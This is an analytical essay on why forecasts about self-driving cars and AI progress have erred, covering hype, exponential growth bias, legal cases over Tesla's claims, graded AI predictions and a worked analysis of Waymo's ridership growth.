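The AI label alone can help a start-up raise money. In 2019 the British investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European companies classed as AI start-ups and found no evidence that AI was important to the products of about 40% of them. Companies with the label attracted 15% to 50% more funding than other software companies. In many cases an outside database had applied the label, but few founders had a reason to correct it. The Brookings Institution counted about $80 billion of investment and acquisitions in self-driving between 2014 and 2017, when companies announced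 most of their 2020 and 2021 deadlines.

### How the claims travel

News coverage often begins with a company's announcement. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of Oxford University studied 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published in 2018. Nearly 60% were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. About 12% of the articles mentioned Musk. The study predates ChatGPT and covers one country, so the proportions may be different now or elsewhere, but the reason for them remains. An announcement gives a reporter a named speaker and a deadline to build a story around, which the problem of handling many rare driving situations does not.

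Demonstrations spread in the same way. Tennant and Stilgoe describe how developers post videos of test drives, often sped up, with coloured boxes around the objects the car has recognised. In *Trials and tribulations*, Stilgoe calls public trials a poor indication of possible urban futures. In 2016 the car-parts company Delphi told a US Senate committee that its car had driven 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York with no human input 99% of the time. If that share also held by distance, a person drove about 34 miles, probably including the difficult ones.

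Repetition also makes a claim sound more certain. Stilgoe (2017) observes in *Seeing Like a Tesla* that self-driving was once seen as impossible and is now "sold as inevitable". A politician or rival who believes self-driving is inevitable has little reason to ask when it will arrive and some reason to prepare early. Their preparations then look like independent confirmation that it is coming.

### Critics who repeat the sales pitch

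In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. The critic accepts the promoter's account of what a technology can do but presents it as harmful instead of beneficial. Vinsel's main example was critics of social media who accepted the companies' claims of power over people's minds without questioning them. He thought critics had an incentive to do this, because criticizing an enormous threat attracts more attention and research money than criticizing a product that works badly.

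The debate over the ethics of self-driving cars shows what he meant. Starting in 2016, the Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected about 40 million decisions on whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The experiment assumes that the car can tell a doctor from a criminal and choose between them. Tennant and Stilgoe argue that asking such questions means accepting the industry's story of autonomy instead of challenging it.

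In May 2016, Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla drove under a truck with Autopilot on. Stilgoe reports that federal investigators found Brown's hands were off the wheel for 37 of the 37½ minutes in which Autopilot was steering. He touched the wheel eight times in response to warnings, and would have had at least ten seconds to react had he seen the truck. The danger was that a driver trusted a system that needed watching, which a debate about cars that drive perfectly well did little to address.

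Criti-hype is a useful reminder to check where a critic's premises come from, but it doesn't show that they are false, since some technologies are as powerful as their makers claim. A warning that AI will soon do its own research rests on the same evidence as the matching sales pitch, and both are only as credible as that evidence. Calling the warning hype because it helps a company's share price is an argument about motive and doesn't address the evidence.

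Sceptics also have something to gain. Several critics of Autopilot in 2016 worked for rival carmakers. Stilgoe quotes an engineer at Volvo, which sold a competing system, who called Autopilot "an unsupervised wannabe", and a Cadillac spokesman who presented the delay of Cadillac's system as a sign of responsibility. Their complaint about the name was fair, but it also helped their employers. Short sellers profit when a share price falls. Writers such as Gary Marcus have built an audience that expects to hear why the latest model disappoints, just as promoters have audiences that expect breakthroughs.

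Sceptics also lose little when they are wrong. Nobody sues a sceptic for saying that a car will never work, and few people remember the remark once the car works. Brooks is unusual in reviewing his predictions every year.

### People do underestimate exponential growth

Promoters answer doubters by saying that human intuition copes poorly with exponential growth, which is true. Kurzweil contrasted the "intuitive linear" view of the future with his own exponential one, and Schrittwieser made the same complaint about people who saw a plateau in AI.

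In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an imaginary pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. At the same rate of growth, the answer is about 22,000. In their experiments it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. The error was larger when growth was faster. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities. Wagenaar and Han Timmers later found that more data points didn't help either.

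Psychologists call this exponential growth bias, and they studied it during the coronavirus pandemic. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans in March 2020 tended to see the growth in cases as linear. Correcting this mistake increased support for social distancing. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people made smaller errors when told how long cases took to double than when told the daily percentage growth.

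Logarithmic charts, the obvious remedy, are hard for many people to read. Alessandro Romano and colleagues plotted the same COVID-19 deaths on linear and logarithmic scales and asked Americans in which of two weeks deaths had risen more. About 84% answered correctly from the linear chart and 41% from the logarithmic one. An audience that sees a logarithmic chart of AI progress in a talk may therefore take in the speaker's conclusion without being able to read the evidence for it.

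None of these experiments can show whether a particular trend is exponential. Wagenaar and Sagaria made the growth in their study exponential, so they could mark any lower answer as wrong. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If someone saw the first six periods of the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and guessed 800 for period 12, they would be close to the true value of 804. But anyone who assumed the growth was exponential would expect 4,096 and see the guess as a severe case of the bias.

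The bias can also help promoters. A person who underestimates how fast a capability will grow is likely to underestimate how fast its cost will grow too. Under a scaling law, each further tenfold cut in errors multiplies the data needed, but an investor who assumes linear growth will expect the second cut to cost about as much as the first. Forecasters who calculate an extrapolation instead of guessing it avoid this bias, but they may still choose the wrong curve.

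### What a broken promise costs

American law treats a false statement about what a product does now very differently from a wrong prediction about what it will do. Under a 1995 federal law, investors usually can't sue over a company's forecast if it came with meaningful warnings, or if they can't show that the speaker knew it was false. Musk's latest promise is a forecast, which Ehsan points out was personal and separate from the company's official guidance.

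In the best-known official case against Tesla, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused the company in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. In December 2025 the department adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing and avoided the suspension in February 2026. It also went to court that month to have the finding overturned.

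In 2016, Germany's transport minister asked Tesla to rename Autopilot, as Stilgoe records. Tesla replied with a survey in which 98% of German owners knew the system's limits. Tesla kept the name in California for almost another decade.

Customers may have a stronger case than regulators, because they paid for something specific. Tesla announced in 2016 that its new cars had "full self-driving hardware". In August 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, allowed California buyers of the software to sue as a class over that claim and over Tesla's failure to demonstrate a long autonomous drive. In April 2026, Teslarati reports, Musk admitted that cars with the computer Tesla introduced in 2019 would never run the unsupervised software. He has not said when the promised transfers to newer cars will start or how large the discount will be. Owners who transfer would still count as subscribers,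 and the number of subscribers affects Musk's pay.

Shareholders have had less success. Some sued in 2023 over Musk's statements about self-driving, but a federal judge dismissed their complaint in 2024. Others sued in Texas in August 2025, after videos of driving errors by the first Austin robotaxis pushed down Tesla's share price.

The largest sum was the $243 million that a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay in August 2025 over a 2019 crash, in which a car on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. The family's lawyers argued that Tesla had led drivers to trust the system too much. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The award is about one seven-thousandth of Tesla's market value, which can change by more than that in a few minutes of trading.

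US agencies have also pursued false claims about AI, mostly by small companies. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. The Federal Trade Commission announced five cases that September, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. They allege that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand.

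All of these cases concerned claims about the present. Saniger is being prosecuted because he allegedly claimed that his software already worked. Had he told investors he was 99% confident that it would work next year, prosecutors would have had to prove that he didn't believe it.

### In defence of the optimists

Many optimists believe their predictions. Christiano bet his own money, and Quiggin had nothing to sell. One developer whom Tennant and Stilgoe interviewed described how a sincere mistake comes about. A few clever engineers start a company, and within a couple of months they have a car that follows a map and the white lines on the road. Their progress is fast, and they expect it to continue. Then they encounter roadworks and the changing seasons, and find they lack the basic technology to deal with them.

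The public can hear mostly early dates even if no one lies. Suppose ten founders honestly estimate when driverless taxis will work, and their answers range from 2020 to 2040. Investors who want a return within seven years will fund the two or three with the earliest dates, and reporters will interview the founders who got funded. The public will then hear forecasts that are far too optimistic.

Promises can also help bring about what they predict. The chip industry used Moore's law as a target. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best car covered 7 of about 150 miles. DARPA repeated the race a year later with a larger prize, and five vehicles finished, as Stilgoe recounts. Engineers from those teams went on to run Google's driverless-car project and several of its rivals. Few sober estimates in 2004 would have justified the expense.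 Musk, too, helped make electric cars mainstream and built reusable rockets after many people had doubted both, as the Los Angeles Times acknowledges.

This defence justifies announcing a goal better than it justifies announcing a date. Money can buy engineers, sensors and test miles, but General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise and ended up without a robotaxi service. Waymo, whose founding company could wait, reached fifteen cities. A promise without a year might have raised less money, but customers who paid in 2019 for a car that would drive itself would have known what they were buying.

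## How accurate have dated forecasts about AI been?

Outside driving, dated forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions. Enthusiasts have tended to expect AI to change jobs and daily life sooner than it did, while cautious experts have tended to underestimate how fast AI's test scores would rise. How bad the record looks also depends on who grades the forecasts, because many forecasters grade their own.

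### Two verdicts on Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil made 108 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He later judged 89 of them "entirely correct", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, volunteers graded his predictions for 2009 and thought only about half had come true.

Vague wording explains part of the difference, since a generous reader will accept a loose prediction that a strict reader rejects. One commenter on the volunteers' results pointed out that unclear wording also hurts Kurzweil, because readers may mistake his prediction for a different one, which will usually turn out false.

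Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who organised that assessment, repeated it for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019. He split them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers rated them on a five-point scale. About half of the ratings were "false" and another 15% "weakly false", while "true" and "weakly true" together made up 24%. The volunteers unanimously rejected five statements, all about lifelike three-dimensional calls or virtual touch. Kurzweil did much better on privacy. He predicted that people would use strong encryption but that databases would still record almost every move they made.

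Two of the failed predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely by 2019, came true in 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology had been good enough for years, but most people had preferred to meet in person. Some readers think Kurzweil's predictions are just ten years early. Grading the same list again in 2029, which is also his deadline for human-level AI, would test this.

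### Hinton, Amodei and Musk

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though it might take ten. The ten years have now passed. Nobody formally scored the forecast, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic then employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

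That is a fair defence of the technical claim, since programs now match radiologists at spotting some conditions. But it doesn't justify the career advice, because radiologists also decide which scans to do, perform procedures and discuss results with other doctors. A student who took Hinton's advice would have missed a well-paid profession that is short of staff.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. He didn't say whose code he meant. He was wrong about the industry as a whole, since Google put its own share at well over 30% a month later and most companies were not ahead of Google. In October 2025 Amodei said that AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, but outsiders could not check this claim.

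The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to how much work remains. If writing code were the whole job and AI did 90% of it, programmers would work about ten times as fast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave a median estimate in the group's mid-2026 forecast that AI made programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast. Amodei had said that people would still have to specify what the software should do.

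Elon Musk has moved his date for human-level AI much as he moved his dates for driverless cars. In July 2020 he expected AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. In March 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. In January 2026 he said this might happen by the end of that year and would happen by 2027 at the latest. He never named a test, but the first two forecasts were wrong on any ordinary reading. At the end of 2025, the best model METR had measured had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about five hours. Musk's most cautious forecast, from 2022, is still open. He said he would be surprised if human-level AI had not arrived by 2029.

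Around the time of Tesla's 2026 shareholders' meeting, Musk replied "Welcome to the singularity" to a video on the subject, Fakti.bg reported. He gave no checkable date, but he did give one for Tesla's humanoid robot, which he wants in mass production by the end of 2027. In 2024 he had hoped to make it in large numbers for other companies in 2026.

### How the AI 2027 authors graded themselves

The AI 2027 scenario is easier to grade because it includes many numerical predictions for particular months. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares how far each quantity moved with how far the scenario predicted it would move. A score of 1 means that the quantity moved as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The paper concludes that progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

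The scenario's largest miss on a test was its forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models fix real software faults. The best score was forecast to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, which was less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

The 65% figure depends on how the authors combined their results. They averaged within categories first because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less central. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors published all three figures.

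When they graded the scenario again in mid-2026, the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. But they had also dropped old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. They acknowledged that public concern about AI had grown far less than they predicted, and that China had not merged its AI projects into the national effort the scenario describes.

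A score for pace assumes that the world is following the scenario's path and only the speed is uncertain. That assumption matters most for the part readers remember, the rapid takeoff after AI automates coding, which the scenario places in 2027 and nobody can grade yet. The authors moved their dates later during 2025, but in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

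Kokotajlo has earned some credit for an earlier forecast, a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026 that he wrote in 2021. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander thought it could pass for a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of what happened, though he is not a neutral judge because he helped write AI 2027. An outsider was less favorable in grading Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which he expected human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, four as undecided, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fade.

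### Experts who expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across this question and three about written tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

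Even people who worried about sudden progress thought the medal unlikely. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how abruptly AI will advance, discussed a bet on it in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. But the medal is weaker evidence of a leap than it seems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and that the sixth was far beyond them.

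The institute's newer panel has made the same kind of error. At the end of 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost at once, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The jump was smaller than it looked, but solving two more problems should not have been enough to reach the 2030 forecast within weeks.

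In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

These forecasters still give some of the latest long-range dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition is demanding, since the system must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their underestimate of a year of test scores is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, though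 it doesn't prove it.

The wording of some of the institute's questions makes its results harder to interpret. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objects that the institute asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios in 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. A panellist who was certain that progress would be slow but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid would have appeared to give rapid progress a 23% chance.

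Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, whose median forecast was around 2050, shows how one wrong input can make a forecast too late. According to a review by Alexander, quoted by a reader under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and the price of computing, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was nearer 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes algorithms about 4 times as efficient and the second about 240 times. Her estimate relied mainly on one study of an old image-recognition task where the easy gains had already been made. Cotra had said she was least sure of this input, and in 2022 she moved her median to about 2040.

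### The walls that gave way

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in March 2022, Gary Marcus argued that making models larger would not make them reliable, and that AI needed to combine deep learning with explicit symbols and rules. GPT-4 came out a year later and was far better than its predecessors. Marcus can fairly reply that models still make things up, but his headline described progress as stopping, and the article gave no score or date that would have proved him wrong.

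In November 2024 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's next large model was a smaller improvement than earlier ones had been, and Marcus declared himself vindicated. OpenAI announced o3 the next month. The best score rose from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and from 55% to 72% on SWE-bench Verified.

The reports may still have been accurate about pretraining, because o3's gains came largely from reasoning training. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The error was to treat a limit on pretraining as a limit on AI progress, when developers had found another way to improve their models.

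The next pause came in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed many users and the New Yorker raised the possibility that AI would not get much better. Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, had a time horizon more than three times GPT-5's, by METR's central estimates.

Marcus has done better with specific predictions. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring no GPT-5-sized advance, no robust fix for models making up facts, and only modest profits. He later marked these predictions as correct, and they seem to have been. But it is much easier to predict that a particular thing won't happen within ten months than to show that a whole method has reached its limits.

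### Surveys and older predictions

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to interest an audience, though few people will remember to check. Experts' dates resembled those of non-experts, and predictions current at the time resembled ones that had already failed.

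Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, then examined five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers hoped for a significant advance in a single summer. They concluded that experts were generally overconfident and unreliable about dates. The 95 dates came from public statements, though, and people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to say so publicly than people who expect it in a century.

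A survey reduces this problem by asking many researchers at once. AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times, asking when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the year by which the median answer put the chance of this at 50%.

| Survey | Median year | Years away |
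|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected date moved 19 years closer while only eight years passed, whereas the last column would hardly change if human-level AI had always seemed twenty years away. Researchers seem to have responded to events, particularly between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. However, their latest answer falls within Armstrong and Sotala's range of 15 to 25 years, so anyone who considers that range a bad sign can say that the experts now make the same forecast as many other people.

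The survey also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the median answer in 2024 was 2098. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the two answers should be close. But they differ by 56 years, almost three times as much as the main estimate has moved since 2016. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects as a known weakness of expert surveys, along with a tendency to attract optimists. Only about 10% of those invited to the latest AI Impacts survey replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because they now publish less.

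Some of the researchers' shorter-range forecasts put AI milestones too late. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write a good high-school history essay around 2026, but ChatGPT was doing so by 2023.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events, moved even more. In 2020 the median date for the first general AI system was about fifty years away. By early 2025 it was about 2031, but over the next year it moved later, to about 2033. The question requires the system to assemble a model car as well as pass written tests, so progress in chatbots alone would not be enough.

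### Tests too slow, deployment too fast?

Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive at the rate that people who forecast early dates expect, but more useful at the rate that people who forecast late dates expect. Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Kurzweil's about virtual meetings, and most of the promises about driverless cars fit the second half of his claim.

The best test of both halves is a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. Most respondents followed the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was unusually optimistic about the speed of progress.

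| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
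| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two forecasts of test scores were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. This suggests that cautious experts tend to underestimate progress on tests more than forecasters in general do. Scores may also rise quickly partly because developers train for the benchmarks, which forecasters who consider only underlying ability will miss.

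Revenue contradicts the simple version of the pattern. It measures use, yet even these optimists predicted only about half of it. The starting figure they saw was out of date, but Epoch AI calculated that tripling the correct figure, $6.4 billion, in a year would still have given only $19.2 billion. A distinction between kinds of deployment fits the evidence better. Forecasters have expected too much where AI has to replace a whole job, work in the physical world or change people's habits, and too little where customers can just pay for software and start using it.

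The same survey warns against using short-term accuracy to choose between long-term dates. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the scored questions was also unrelated to people's views about catastrophe by 2100. Individual participants did worse than a formula that extended the current trend, and even the group's median did not beat it. Many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly, which suits such a formula, but the result is still some evidence against the view that expert judgment improves greatly on extrapolation.

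The same forecasters who underestimated the speed of progress in AI also overestimated it in green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

Selective memory makes this record look more dramatic. Hinton's remark and Marcus's headline are widely repeated because they failed, but few people quote the radiologists who said in 2016 that hospitals would still need them. By choosing which failed predictions to quote, a writer can make it look as if enthusiasts, or sceptics, are always wrong without misquoting anyone.

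Complete lists of forecasts are more informative than selected examples. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded all 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its own team did the grading, and a hit rate of about half could reflect poor judgment about easy questions or good judgment about hard ones. Readers could tell which only if the forecasts included probabilities. If events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, the forecaster knows how much to trust those numbers, even though about 30% of the events don't happen.

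## How can a reader tell sustained progress from an early curve?

Few people who predict when an AI advance will arrive have a graded record of past predictions, so a reader usually has to judge the claim itself. Seven questions help, and they need only simple arithmetic. They apply equally to claims that progress will continue and claims that it is about to stop.

### Seven tests

1. What is on the axis, and is it the thing promised? A chart supports a claim only about the quantity it plots, so a claim about anything else needs a further argument to connect the two. A strict reader can take this too far and dismiss every indirect measure, although the thing people care about often has no direct one.

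2. Which input buys the gain, and how fast must it grow? If each doubling of the output takes four times as much of the input, five more doublings take 1,024 times as much, and someone has to pay for it. This sum is too gloomy when developers find a cheaper method, as they did with reasoning training in 2024.

3. How many further doublings does the claim need, against how many have been observed? In Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast error, uncertainty about the rate of improvement outweighs all future shocks once a forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back. Doublings from a tiny base can make a record look better than it is, because a firm with ten cars can double its fleet by buying ten more.

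4. Is there a known ceiling? A percentage score stops at 100, and a city has only so many people who want a taxi. Growth with four doublings left below its ceiling has hardly begun to slow, while growth with one left is already at the bend. But some ceilings move, since cheap enough taxis would attract people who now drive themselves.

5. Does the use need average or near-perfect performance? A system that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step job without a mistake 36% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it 82% of the time. The first can be useful if a person checks the result, and the second may still be too unreliable if nobody does. A reader who applies this test rigidly will miss that people can rearrange work to make mistakes cheaper, for example by having remote staff help a confused car.

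6. Do independent measures agree? Every measure has faults, but two measures with different methods and different owners are unlikely to share them. Agreement can be an illusion, because ten news reports that repeat one announcement amount to a single measurement.

7. Has the forecaster named a result that would prove the claim wrong? Naming one forces the forecaster to think about how the claim could fail, and it gives everyone else a way to check. A claim without such a result may still be true, and a forecaster can also name one so unlikely that the claim risks nothing.

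### Waymo's rides as a worked case

In the spring of 2026, Waymo's ride count looked like a steady exponential. Oh reports in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in late March 2026. That tenfold rise over 22 months works out to a doubling every 6.6 months. At that pace, Waymo would have reached about 1.2 million rides a week by early December. On 4 December, dpa still put the number at more than 500,000.

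Growth had already slowed during the period used to calculate the average doubling time of 6.6 months. Waymo first passed 250,000 rides a week in April 2025, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, so ridership doubled 2.3 times in the first eleven months and only once in the next eleven. Extrapolating from the second period alone would still have predicted about 840,000 rides a week by early December, far above the reported number.

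The reported number is out of date. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, published in December, attributes it to a company announcement earlier in the year. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, Alphabet gave no weekly figure with its results in July or October, and a Waymo spokesperson repeated "over half a million" on 17 November. The reports agree because they all rely on the March announcement, so they fail the sixth test. "More than 500,000" would also be true whether the actual number was 510,000 or 900,000.

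Milestones are also a poor basis for estimating growth, because companies announce round numbers when they reach them and don't report the figures in between. Waymo claimed about 400,000 rides a week in mid-February 2026 and 500,000 six weeks later. At that rate, rides would double every four or five months. But rides in California, which made up more than half of the total, grew by only 1% between February and March.

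That last figure comes from the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which requires companies to report on their driverless passenger services every quarter (CPUC, *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*). Waymo keeps parts of its filings confidential, but the monthly totals are public. The table combines totals compiled by Platform Aeronaut with Hubbard's figure for September 2026. The totals for April and June 2026 may leave out some rides, because the number is withheld in at least one filing. All three months have 30 days, so they are easy to compare.

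| Month | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Ceiling of a logistic curve through the three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 92,002 | 776,058 | 1,416,158 | 1.5 million |
| June | 188,847 | 583,262 | 1,348,926 | 2.6 million |
| September | 354,124 | 1,016,546 | 1,528,823 | 1.7 million |

Growth did slow. Rides rose by 187% between the first two Septembers and by 50% between the next two, so the doubling time went from 8 months to 20. The number of rides added also fell, from about 662,000 to 512,000. In February 2026 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said "This is an inflection point", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). She meant that the service was taking off, but California's figures better fit the mathematical meaning, which here is the point where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow.

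The last column shows why a ceiling can't be inferred from the slowdown. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so it can fit each of these sets of three points exactly, and the resulting ceilings range from 1.5 to 2.6 million rides a month. Waymo exceeded the lowest in September, five months after the last data point used to estimate it. The highest depends on June 2025, when Waymo suspended service during protests in Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to Donnelly's *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California*. One bad month among the three can raise the estimated ceiling by about a million rides a month.

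### A ceiling, a supply limit or an interruption?

The dip in Waymo rides in the summer of 2026 was mostly an interruption in growth. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way, according to a recall report from the federal road safety agency, NHTSA (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and began to return to freeways at the end of July. Hubbard calculates that California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, and then jumped to 357,000 in September. A reader who concluded in August that Waymo had reached its limit would have been wrong within weeks.

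But the slowdown began before May, so the pause can't explain it. Rides grew by 25% between September and November 2025, but by only 11% in the five months to April 2026.

A shortage of cars doesn't explain it well either. Waymo fulfilled about 95% of ride requests in California in every quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. This figure somewhat overstates how well Waymo met demand, because someone who sees a long wait in the app may close it without requesting a ride. But more recent evidence also counts against a shortage. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and the miles they drove with no ride assigned rose by half. Hubbard lists a fleet that had outgrown demand as one possible reason, along with preparations for new areas and an uneven recovery from the freeway pause.

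Waymo's growth was limited more by permission than by its supply of cars. In July Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reported that a delayed state decision was keeping Waymo out of parts of Northern and Southern California and preventing it from charging for rides in its new vehicle, the Ojai. The CPUC (2026) approved the expansion and the paid rides on 14 August, and the area in Waymo's filings grew from five counties to eighteen. Waymo said it would expand gradually, so the September figures show little of the effect.

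Waymo is still far from a statewide ceiling on demand. Donnelly puts Uber and Lyft at 25 to 27 million trips a month in California, about sixteen times Waymo's September total, so Waymo would have to double its monthly trips four times to match them. Demand may be much closer to its limit within the five counties at current fares, but Waymo can raise that limit by lowering prices or serving more places.

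Most likely, Waymo had begun to saturate the area it was allowed to serve, and the freeway pause then made growth look worse than it was. The next figures will not clearly show whether this is right, because California barred the company from freeways again on 11 November. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, quotes the state's condition for lifting the ban, which has no date attached: Waymo must show it has taken "effective corrective actions".

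Waymo will almost certainly miss its own target. Its *2025 year in review* (2025) described the company as on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. With California at 357,000, the other states would have to supply about 643,000. In March, when the total was 500,000, they supplied about 192,000, so their rides would have to more than triple in nine months. If California's share has stayed the same since March, Waymo gave about 580,000 rides a week in September. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because most of the cities where it has launched since March are in other states.

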